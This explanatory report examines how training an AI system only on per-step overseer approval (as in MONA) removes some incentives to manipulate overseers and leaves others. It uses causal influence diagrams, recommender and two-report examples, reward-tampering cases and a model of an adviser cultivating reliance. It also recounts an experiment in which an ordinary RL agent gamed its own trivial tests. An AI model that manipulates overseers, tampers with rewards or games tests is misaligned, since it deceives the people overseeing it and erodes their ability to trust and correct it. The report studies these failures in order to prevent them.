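# Which manipulation incentives one-step approval removes and which it leaves

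## What is one-step approval, and why might it stop manipulation?

One-step approval is a method of training an AI system in which an overseer (a person, a group or another model) scores each of the system's actions, and that score is the only one used to train the system on that action. The score, or approval, can reflect what the overseer expects the action to lead to, but training leaves out what actually happens afterwards, including the scores that later actions receive. Interest in the method comes mostly from AI safety, where some researchers have argued that it gives a system no reason to manipulate its overseer. The argument has a strong version from 2014 and a weaker one from 2025.

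### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on numerical scores. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard description in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner, or agent, starts with a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action. One time step later it receives a number (the reward) and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning changes the policy to increase rewards. A step can be any size. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. For a language model, a step could be one message or one whole task, as long as the step receives a single score.

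"Rewards go up" leaves open which rewards. The usual answer is the return, which adds up the next reward and all the ones after it, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. A third reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return if γ is 0.9, 2.5 if γ is 0.5, and nothing if γ is 0. When γ is 0, the return is just the first reward, R₁, and Sutton and Barto call an agent that maximises it "myopic".

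Ordinary reinforcement learning and one-step optimisation therefore differ in a single term, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, show by writing out both rules. If r(s, a) is the score for action a in state s, then:

- ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest r(s, a) + the expected discounted sum of all later scores;
- one-step optimisation looks for the action with the highest r(s, a).

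The extra term lets a chess program learn to give up a piece now and win the game later. When the scores come from a person's judgement, it can also teach an agent to manipulate that person. An action raises later scores if it improves the agent's later work, but also if it makes the person easier to please, and training reinforces both kinds of action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating and trains on the answers. Over time, the assistant may learn to shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, or towards a general habit of giving high ratings. Without the extra term, the first nudge in that direction gets no credit for the ratings that follow.

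### One step, but not short-sighted

An agent trained without the later terms can still play a sensible long game if the overseer scores each move by where it is likely to lead. In chess, a quiet developing move might score 8 and a capture that exposes the king might score 2. The agent can learn openings from these scores even though no later score counts towards an opening move. If it instead got 1 for a win and 0 for every other move, it would learn nothing about openings at γ = 0, because every opening move would score 0.

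Farquhar and colleagues write the score as the sum of an immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. They therefore call their method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The estimate can take a lot of work to produce, and they suggest that it could draw on a prediction market or an entire research project. But the overseer has to predict the action's results rather than wait to see them, because a score that depends on real outcomes can reintroduce the later terms.

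One-step approval goes against standard advice. Sutton and Barto warn designers not to reward a chess program for taking pieces, because it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. They think the reward should convey what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. An overseer who scores moves by predicting how well they will turn out also conveys a good deal about how to play. The agent then picks up the overseer's mistakes about chess, and it will rarely learn a brilliant move that the overseer takes for a blunder. The benefit is that training reinforces a long plan only through steps that each already look good to the overseer.

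### From TAMER to MONA

People trained agents with one-step approval before anyone proposed it as a safety measure. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a human trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The agent builds a model of the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up future feedback. Knox and Stone's reason was practical: an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects, so the feedback labels that action directly and summing would be unnecessary computation.

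Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), found a stronger reason. They reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and saw that 45 had given more positive reward than negative. With a long horizon, this can lead the agent to avoid its goal. If an agent can repeat a loop that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, the loop is worth about 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 at γ = 0.99, and its value is infinite at γ = 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward, so the agent gets more by staying in the loop.

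They tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained agents on models of 19 trainers' feedback, using a range of discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 also yielded more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents did not manipulate anyone, since they were learning from fixed models, but the results clearly show that a long horizon can lead an agent to gain more approval while failing at the task.

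Performance alone does not establish that a discount factor of γ = 0 is the better choice. The trainers had given their feedback to agents that ran at γ = 0 and may have adapted to them, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained agents at the discount factor being tested. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they later got long-horizon learning from human reward to work by turning simple episodic tasks into continuing ones, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the reward.

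Paul Christiano made the safety argument in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most of these ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh does not have to rate every action. An action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so Arthur's decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two.

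Hugh, the overseer, is supposed to rate actions by their expected consequences, so his ratings have to reflect the stakes as well as identify the best action. Christiano imagines that Arthur is about to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour and −100 to a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

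Uesato and colleagues combined these ideas in 2020. They used approval as the reward in off-the-shelf learning algorithms with γ = 0, citing both TAMER and Christiano. They also added a further safeguard, decoupled approval, which separates the action that is scored from the action the agent carries out. Five years later, MONA applied one-step approval to language models and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same scores.

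### The strong claim and the weak claim

Christiano writes that a version of Arthur that learns from examples of Hugh's ratings "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". By contrast, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward, stands to gain from controlling whatever produces the reward. The strong claim is that one-step approval leaves no incentive at all to manipulate the overseer.

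The same essay contains reasons to doubt this. Christiano adds that Arthur's predictions depend partly on Arthur's own conduct, since what Arthur does now affects what Hugh does later. If Hugh rates an action after it happens, the action can influence the rating. Elsewhere Christiano grants that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent which maximises approval might find and take those actions. Christiano's answer was an agent whose internal reasoning steps also follow Hugh's approval, so that it would not look for such errors. This design is much more demanding than training on a score for each action, and Christiano was unsure whether anyone could build it.

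Farquhar and colleagues defend the weak claim that one-step training removes the incentive to prepare future manipulation, meaning acting now so that later actions score higher than they deserve. They support it with a theorem and three sets of experiments. They work with the broader notion of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers do not want. Single-step reward hacking needs only one such action, while in multi-step reward hacking the high total reward depends on at least two steps that work together and would not suffice separately. MONA targets only the multi-step kind. They state that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well, and they give sycophancy (a reply that matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth) as something their method cannot fix.

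The case for one-step approval is pragmatic. A single step usually gives an agent less room to mislead than a long plan does, and the designer can choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If that holds, trading multi-step problems for single-step ones is progress.

### Manipulation, tampering and incentives

Manipulation here means raising approval by influencing the overseer's judgement in ways that do not reflect the action's real worth. An assistant manipulates a manager if it buries the main cost in a report's appendix, but not if it changes the manager's mind with sound evidence. Feedback tampering means influencing the process that produces or records the training signal, so that the signal no longer measures what the designers intended. For example, an assistant could edit the file of scores without changing the manager's opinions. The two can overlap, since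 Uesato and colleagues give an assistant that reshapes its user's preferences as an example of tampering.

In this context, a training set-up creates an incentive for a behaviour when its scores favour that behaviour, regardless of what the system privately wants. Uesato and colleagues make this precise in two ways, by the policy the learning algorithm settles on in the long run and by the direction in which each update pushes the policy.

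A weak model may have an incentive to tamper but never do it because it never finds a way, so a model that behaves well in a test may still have an incentive to manipulate. Uesato and colleagues worry that the same incentive will produce tampering once models are more capable. Proving that the incentive is gone does not guarantee good behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

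### An example with two reports

An assistant writes two reports for a manager, who reads each one and scores it out of 10. Each report is one step. If the assistant states its findings and doubts plainly in the first report, the manager gives both reports a 6. The assistant could instead write the first report to build trust, by echoing the manager's known opinions and dwelling on how careful the analysis has been. The manager finds that report slightly less useful and gives it a 5, but then reads the second one less critically and gives it a 9.

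| First report | Score for the first report | Score for the second report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 6 | 6 |
| Trust-building | 5 | 9 |

The second report is equally good in both cases, so the three extra points come entirely from the change in the manager's judgement. That makes the trust-building report manipulation prepared one step ahead. According to the weak claim, one-step training gives the first report no credit for the second report's score of 9. The strong claim would also have to cover anything the assistant writes in either report to make that same report look better than it is.

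## How does a causal diagram show an incentive to manipulate?

In the two-report example, a table of scores was enough to show that the agent does better by building trust. Designers rarely have such a table before they train a system, but they often know which things can affect which others. A causal influence diagram lets them look for incentives using that knowledge alone. It is a drawing of a decision problem, with arrows from the agent's decision to whatever that decision can affect, including the agent's reward.

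Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training succeeds in maximising its objective. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), researchers have since applied the method to reward tampering, deception and recommendation systems that polarise their users.

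### Nodes and arrows

Each node in a diagram stands for something that can take different values. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, such as a reward. Every other node is a chance node. An arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

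Arrows into a decision node are called information links, and they show what the agent knows when it chooses. People usually draw them as dotted lines.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The decision node is the sprinkler and the utility node is the greenness of the grass. The weather, the weather forecast and the arrival of the newspaper are chance nodes. The arrows are:

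- weather → forecast
- weather → grass
- sprinkler → grass
- forecast → sprinkler (information link)
- newspaper → sprinkler (information link)

Mr Jones would like to control the weather because it affects his grass, but he can't, since no arrow leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

The diagram shows only which nodes can depend on which others. Calculating anything also requires a rule for each chance and utility node that sets its value from the nodes pointing into it and some randomness. The agent's policy is the rule for the decision node, and a policy is optimal if it gives the highest expected utility.

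### The path criterion

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Leave its decision as it is, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let any effects of that change carry through to the utility. If the expected utility changes, the agent's influence on X mattered. In symbols, with X_d for the value X would have had under d, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

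E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account what the agent observes before it decides.

Applying the definition requires numbers, but the diagram alone is enough to tell whether an incentive is possible. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A directed path always follows the arrows forwards.

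One half of the proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would leave X unchanged. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases, the two expectations are equal.

For the other half, suppose a diagram does have such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best decision is 1, with a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0, so there is an incentive. These rules are artificial, but they prove that the diagram alone cannot rule out the incentive.

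Both parts of the path are needed. An older definition counted any variable that the agent would benefit from controlling, even if it couldn't control it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, by that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

### A recommender that changes its users

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The designers want it to find posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to make the user click more predictably.

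The decision node is the choice of posts and the utility node is clicks. There are chance nodes for the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts, which Everitt and colleagues call "influenced user opinions". The original opinions affect the model, which informs the choice of posts. They also affect the influenced opinions. The posts affect clicks in two ways:

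- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The second path runs through the user's opinions, so the system may have an incentive to change them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads from the posts to those opinions, so the system cannot have a control incentive on them.

Suppose the system can show a moderate user ten calm posts, which leave the user moderate, or ten enraging ones, which soon make the user angry.

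| Posts | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from an angry user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 5 | 2 |
| Enraging | 4 | 8 |

Calm posts earn 5 clicks, because the user stays moderate. Enraging posts earn 8, because the user becomes angry, so the best policy is to show enraging posts. If the system still showed enraging posts but the user had the opinions that calm posts would have left, the clicks would fall from 8 to 4. By the definition, the system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Enraging posts are worthwhile only because they change the user, since a moderate user clicks on them less than on calm ones.

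The incentive depends on two arrows, one from the posts to the user's opinions and one from the opinions to the reward. Carey and colleagues observe that designers can do little about the first, because posts will influence people. Designers can remove the second by changing the objective to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. With the numbers above, calm posts would then earn 5 and enraging posts 4, so the system would choose calm ones. It would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it would look for posts the user likes.

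This only works if the prediction is about the original user. If the designers train the click model on people who have been scrolling for an hour, its predictions will include the effects of the earlier posts, and a system that maximises predicted clicks may learn much the same manipulation as before. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post. They also warn that, in general, the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

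Even with a perfect click model, the user's opinions could change. If the 4 in the table were a 6, a moderate user would slightly prefer enraging posts. The redesigned system would then show enraging posts, and the user would become angry as a side effect, although the anger would not increase the system's utility. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this an impact incentive. The graphical test for it is looser, since it requires only that the decision can affect both the variable and the utility, possibly by separate paths.

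### Two ways to tamper with a reward

In the recommender example, the reward is an honest count of clicks, and the manipulation happens in the world that produces them. An agent might also interfere with the process that works out the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of doing so. They separate the reward function, which turns information into a number, from the information it receives. An action can then affect the reward by three paths:

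- **The intended path:** action → state of the world → reward
- **Reward-function tampering:** action → reward function → reward
- **Input tampering:** action → how the world appears to the reward function → the observation it receives → reward

A small grid world illustrates reward-function tampering. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is

(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal).

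The user wants diamonds, so the intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights initially reward rocks instead, but the user will correct them if the agent visits. The grid also has two squares that flip the weights when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises its observed reward will set both weights to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal, it would receive a reward of 3, compared with −1 under the intended weights.

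In a second version, the reward function is fixed, but it counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. Some squares let the agent add fake diamonds to the view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures onto a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. A more realistic case would be a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

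Reward hacking can occur without tampering, as when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function but leaves the function and its inputs unchanged.

An agent that tampers with its inputs may also lose information it needs. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens with pictures of diamonds partly blinds the agent, which makes tampering less attractive. Everitt and colleagues note that this disincentive disappears when the two have separate observations. This is usually the case when the judge is a person, since an assistant can mislead a manager without misleading itself.

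### Where the overseer fits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective function or on the overseer's behaviour. It helps to divide the overseer into parts, because an assistant can raise a manager's score through any of three variables:

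| Variable | Path | Kind of tampering | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager's values | report → values → score | Reward function | Reports praise speed until the manager stops caring about errors |
| The manager's beliefs | report → beliefs about the work → score | Input | A report buries the main cost in an appendix |
| The recorded score | assistant's action → recorded score | Reward function (its output) | The assistant edits the file of scores |

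The manager's values act as the reward function, since they determine how good a piece of work seems. The manager's beliefs are the information those values are applied to. Editing the record bypasses the manager's judgement, and Everitt and colleagues count interference with a reward function's output as a form of reward-function tampering.

Sound evidence takes the same path through beliefs, so the diagram marks the route without separating good influence from bad.

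The trust-building report from the earlier example also works through the manager's beliefs, but its effect comes later. Its path is first report → trust in the assistant → beliefs about the second report → second score. The first report changes how accurately the manager will judge later work, much as the pictures on the lens change what the camera will later record. Whether this gives the assistant an incentive depends on whether the second score is one of its utility nodes when it writes the first report, which is what one-step approval changes.

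Many systems put a reward model between the overseer and the agent. People score some of the agent's work, and developers train a model on their scores to supply the reward. This lengthens the path through beliefs. A misleading report leads to a mistaken score, and training on that score alters the reward model, which serves as the agent's reward function, so the rewards are wrong from then on. Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" only for this kind of influence on how a reward function is trained or updated, while this report uses the term more broadly.

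### What a path can and cannot establish

If the diagram's arrows are right and the path is missing, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, however capable the agent becomes. Farquhar and colleagues use this criterion to prove their theorem about one-step training.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but the actual dependence may be zero. If angry and moderate users clicked on exactly the same posts, the recommender would gain nothing by making anyone angry, yet a cautious designer might still draw the path. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues, in their work on tampering, use diagrams only to assert that an incentive is absent. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so a path that would gain the recommender a hundredth of a click looks the same as one that would gain it a thousand clicks.

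The arrows can be wrong, and data on the system's behaviour may not reveal the mistake. An appendix to *Agent Incentives*, which Carey reproduces, gives an example. Let the decision D be 0 or 1, and let another variable W always equal D. The utility could be W + D or 2 × D. The records would be identical in both cases, with all zeros when D is 0 and a utility of 2 when D is 1. But in the first case there is an arrow from W to the utility, and resetting W to 0 while D stays at 1 lowers the utility to 1. In the second case, resetting W does not change the utility. To find out which case is true, someone has to change W separately from D. A recommender's logs have the same limitation if the user's mood always changes along with the posts.

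Knowing how a system was built helps in drawing its diagram, because the designers chose many of the causal connections, such as what the reward is computed from. They can still miss a connection. A designer might leave out the arrow from an assistant's actions to the file of scores because the assistant has no permission to edit the file. If a bug gave the assistant access, any conclusion that depended on leaving out that arrow would be wrong.

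Whether a diagram shows an incentive also depends on what we count as the agent. Carey discusses an example from Paul Christiano, in which a program learns to estimate the reward each action will lead to and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, so there can be an incentive to control that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, and the path from action to utility doesn't pass through the next state. The diagram then shows no incentive to control that state, though the program behaves exactly as before. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with actor-critic systems, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) learns to score them by predicting reward. The actor behaves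 as if it were trying to control the world, though the single-decision test finds no such incentive. This is a concern for one-step approval because an overseer who scores actions by their expected results is in much the same position as the critic.

The criterion applies to a single decision, but most agents make many. Carey shows that it can still rule incentives out if we analyze one decision and treat all the others as chance nodes. If there is then no path, that decision carries no control incentive on the variable, whatever the policy at the other decisions. If there is a path, the answer can depend on those other decisions. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent has a reason to turn the second wheel to 9 if the first is at 9, but not if the first is at 8, because the lock then stays shut either way.

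## Which incentives disappear when only the current step is rewarded?

One-step training removes every incentive that depends on a later score. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for their method, MONA, by applying the path criterion to two diagrams, one for ordinary reinforcement learning and one for MONA. The diagrams contain the same chain of events but differ in which rewards count as utility nodes.

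### The proof

Take one action and treat the agent's later actions as chance nodes. The action changes the state of the world, that state affects the next one, and so on until the task ends. Each state also affects a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all of these rewards, so each of them is a utility node, and the diagram contains long paths such as:

action → present state → next state → … → later state → later reward

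A path like this runs through every later state to a later reward, so by the criterion, the agent can have an incentive to control any of those states.

MONA trains the action on only two things, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Both depend on the present state, so two short paths remain:

- action → present state → immediate reward
- action → present state → approval

The action still affects later states and rewards, but the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for this action, and no arrow leads from a later state back to the present reward or approval. No path through a later state reaches a utility node, so the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on anything that comes later (the paper's Theorem 3.1).

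Under the theorem, an agent taking action aᵢ has a control incentive on the state sᵢ but not on any later state. This can be confusing because the paper numbers states in two ways. In its training formulas, the agent chooses aᵢ in state sᵢ, and the action leads to sᵢ₊₁. In the proof, the arrow runs from aᵢ to sᵢ, so sᵢ comes after the action. The first numbering would give the agent an incentive to control a state that was settled before it acted. With the proof's numbering, the agent keeps its incentive to control the immediate result of its action and loses the incentive to control anything later.

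An overseer may well want to see the immediate result of an action before scoring it. A reply in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about MONA recommends this for an agent that operates a computer, because an overseer who sees which page a click has opened will make fewer silly mistakes. The theorem still applies in this case, since the immediate result is already on the path to the approval. It would not apply if the overseer waited to see how the whole task turned out, because that would add arrows from later states to the approval.

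The diagram represents the whole "present state" as a single node. After the first report in the two-report example, the manager has an opinion of that report and some level of trust in the assistant. If one node stands for both, the criterion allows an incentive on the whole node. Separate nodes are more informative because the opinion affects the first score, while the trust affects only the second.

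The theorem's claim that agents "have" the remaining incentives is also slightly stronger than the criterion supports, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

### What the agent no longer gains from

Rewarding only the current step removes the incentive to cultivate trust, as in the two-report example. It also removes the incentive to shift the overseer's tastes, so the personal assistant that asks for satisfaction ratings no longer gains by making its user easier to please later. Recommender systems face a similar problem on a larger scale. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) reports that recommenders have traditionally aimed to satisfy users' current desires, but developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning drove users'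 preferences towards the same point. The paper also notes that any recommender will influence preferences to some extent, so removing the incentive won't stop users' tastes from changing.

Finally, the agent no longer gains by steering towards future chances to tamper. An assistant might ask for access to the folder that holds its score file. The request earns nothing in itself and would pay off only when the assistant edited a later score. Under one-step training, that later score cannot reinforce the request. (An action that corrupts its own score is a different matter, because the benefit arrives within the step.)

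In all three cases, the incentive disappears only for the earlier action. When the assistant writes the second report, the second score is a utility node, so the assistant can gain by exploiting any trust that already exists.

### How much patience does manipulation need?

In the two-report example, the plain report scores 6 and leads to another 6, while the trust-building report scores 5 and leads to a 9. With a discount factor of γ, the first report is worth 6 + 6γ if it is plain and 5 + 9γ if it builds trust. Trust-building wins if

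5 + 9γ > 6 + 6γ,

which simplifies to 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3.

| Discount factor | Plain | Trust-building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 13.1 |

The assistant gives up one point now for three points later, so it gains only if it values a later point at more than a third of a present one. This threshold is lower when the manager's trust lasts longer. If the trust lasted forever and added three points to every later report, the gain would be 3γ + 3γ² + 3γ³ + …, or 3γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of a point on the next report relative to a point now. This is more than the one point lost whenever γ is above 1/4.

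Training with a small discount factor still leaves an incentive to manipulate if the later gain is large enough. If manipulation loses one point now but gains 100 points at the next step, any discount factor γ above 0.01 makes it worthwhile. At γ = 0, no later gain can make up for the lost point.

### When trust grows anyway

Now change one number. Suppose the manager enjoys the trust-building report and gives it a 7.

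| First report | Score for the first report | Score for the second report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 6 | 6 |
| Trust-building | 7 | 9 |

A one-step agent writes the trust-building report because 7 is higher than 6. The manager's trust then grows, and the second report gets its inflated 9. The diagram is the same as before, and the theorem still holds even though the agent ends up with more trust, because it gains nothing from that trust when it writes the first report.

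The agent would still choose the report that scored 7 if it annoyed the manager so much that the second score fell to 2. That choice would give a worse total over two reports, 9 instead of 12, but the second score doesn't affect the decision. The agent is indifferent to the manager's future trust, so it will raise it, lower it or leave it alone, depending on what earns the most approval now.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make the same distinction in more general terms. They focus on "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to specify what we want and easy for deliberate action to do harm. They show how to train an agent that has no incentive to control something delicate, but warn that the agent may still systematically affect it as a side effect. The result is safe only if the delicate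 thing is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

An overseer's trust is probably less stable than a puzzle box, which is hard to open by accident. An agreeable tone and a confident manner can win approval for a report and also make the reader trust its writer. An agent that seeks only immediate approval may therefore keep increasing the overseer's trust without aiming to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that one example of ordinary behaviour with bad results is enough to show that something is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

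The MONA paper also says that the method doesn't guarantee safety from reward hacking. An agent could set up a reward hack "by accident" if the set-up happened to score well at the time. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead takes the best path by luck and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent could stumble on a harmful long-term plan in the same way.

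They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because bad long-term plans that look good are hard to find in the real world. This argument works well for elaborate plans, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the blind spot, but it is weaker for trust, which can build up through pleasant but unremarkable replies.

### An adviser whose influence grows with use

The two versions of the example differ in whether building trust lowers or raises immediate approval. Oberman (2026) treats this effect as a variable in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which models an AI adviser that can affect the world only through a person who may follow its advice.

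The central quantity is ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε and what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. If T₀ describes how the world changes when the person acts alone, and D how it changes when they follow the message, then:

- next state of the world ~ (1 − ε)T₀ + εD
- next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

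Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. For example, if ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0, then ε rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. Growth slows as ε approaches 1 because less behaviour is still independent.

In each round the adviser can either answer or cultivate. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful, so it costs an amount c of immediate approval. The total approval for a message is

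q + αε,

where q is what its content earns and α is how much reliance adds, since a person who already defers to the adviser questions it less and rates it higher. A message changes ε only from the next round on, so the adviser has to wait for any benefit from cultivation.

Whether cultivation pays is then the same kind of calculation as with the two reports. Starting from no influence, one cultivating message raises ε by η. That adds αη to the next round's approval, αη(1 − δ) to the one after, and so on. With discounting, these gains come to αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), which exceeds the cost c when γ is above

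γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Oberman proves that an adviser whose patience is at or below this threshold does best by always answering. The threshold is above zero as long as cultivation reduces the current reward, so a one-step adviser, which has zero patience, answers.

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.1 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 1/2. At γ = 0.45 the adviser never cultivates. At γ = 0.55 it cultivates for two rounds, which raises ε to 0.19, and answers in every round after that. A more patient adviser cultivates for longer, and at γ = 0.9 it continues until ε is at least 8/9. Its later messages may be helpful, but by then the person follows most of what it recommends.

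The length of the relationship can matter as much as the discount factor. Oberman considers a system whose memory resets after a fixed number of rounds, returning the person's reliance to zero. With a slower η of 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the best policy in an unlimited relationship is to cultivate. In a session of fifteen rounds, a cultivating message in the first round adds only about 0.097 of later approval, less than the 0.1 the system gives up by sending it. In a session of sixteen rounds, the message adds about 0.102, so one extra round changes the best policy from never cultivating to cultivating.

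A reset removes the incentive to cultivate reliance by ending the session before doing so becomes worthwhile. The faster the adviser can build reliance, the shorter the session has to be. If η is 0.1 instead of 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, cultivation is already worthwhile in a session of three rounds. The result also assumes that the reset clears the person's trust, but wiping a chatbot's memory doesn't do that, and Oberman notes that influence within a session can be large if the person starts out trusting. A reset also doesn't undo what has already happened, so someone who gave up a job on the adviser's recommendation is still without it when the next session begins.

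If cultivation loses no immediate approval, the threshold falls to zero and, as Oberman puts it, "the horizon plays no role". An adviser with any patience will then cultivate. At γ = 0, both kinds of message earn the same approval, so one-step training gives the adviser no reason to prefer either. Oberman's model doesn't cover messages that build reliance and also earn more immediate approval, like the trust-building report with a score of 7, but its equations imply that a one-step adviser would cultivate in every round. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ε would reach 0.65 after ten rounds and 0.90 after twenty-two.

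An overseer who checks each message separately may not notice when one builds reliance. In Oberman's model, such a message can recommend exactly what the person would have done anyway, so the overseer can't detect the problem from the recommended action.

The model is deliberately simple. Reliance depends on how hard the adviser cultivates it, not on whether the advice is good. The model also omits changes in what the person wants, which are left for future work. The switch at sixteen rounds results from the chosen numbers, so it doesn't indicate how long a real chat session should be. More generally, one-step training protects against cultivating reliance only to the extent that doing so lowers approval, or that the agent has no other tendency to do it.

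### Three training experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether real training follows the theorem. In three tasks, they compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, using the same step-by-step scores for both. The only difference was whether later scores could reinforce earlier actions.

**Writing tests.** In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The score for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems, evaluated it on 500, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good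 at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly exploiting the set-up. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list. Its code then returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and was shorter than code that sorted. The MONA agent learned to sort the list. The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent in training but lower on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents had tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced that strategy.

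A correct but trivial test earns full marks in the first step, so the agent loses no reward by writing easy tests. This resembles Oberman's case of free cultivation, where one-step training is neutral. There was no score for coverage, so such a score can't explain the MONA agent's broader tests. The model probably already tended to write reasonably varied tests, and one-step training did little to discourage this. A model that initially tended to write trivial tests might well have kept writing them.

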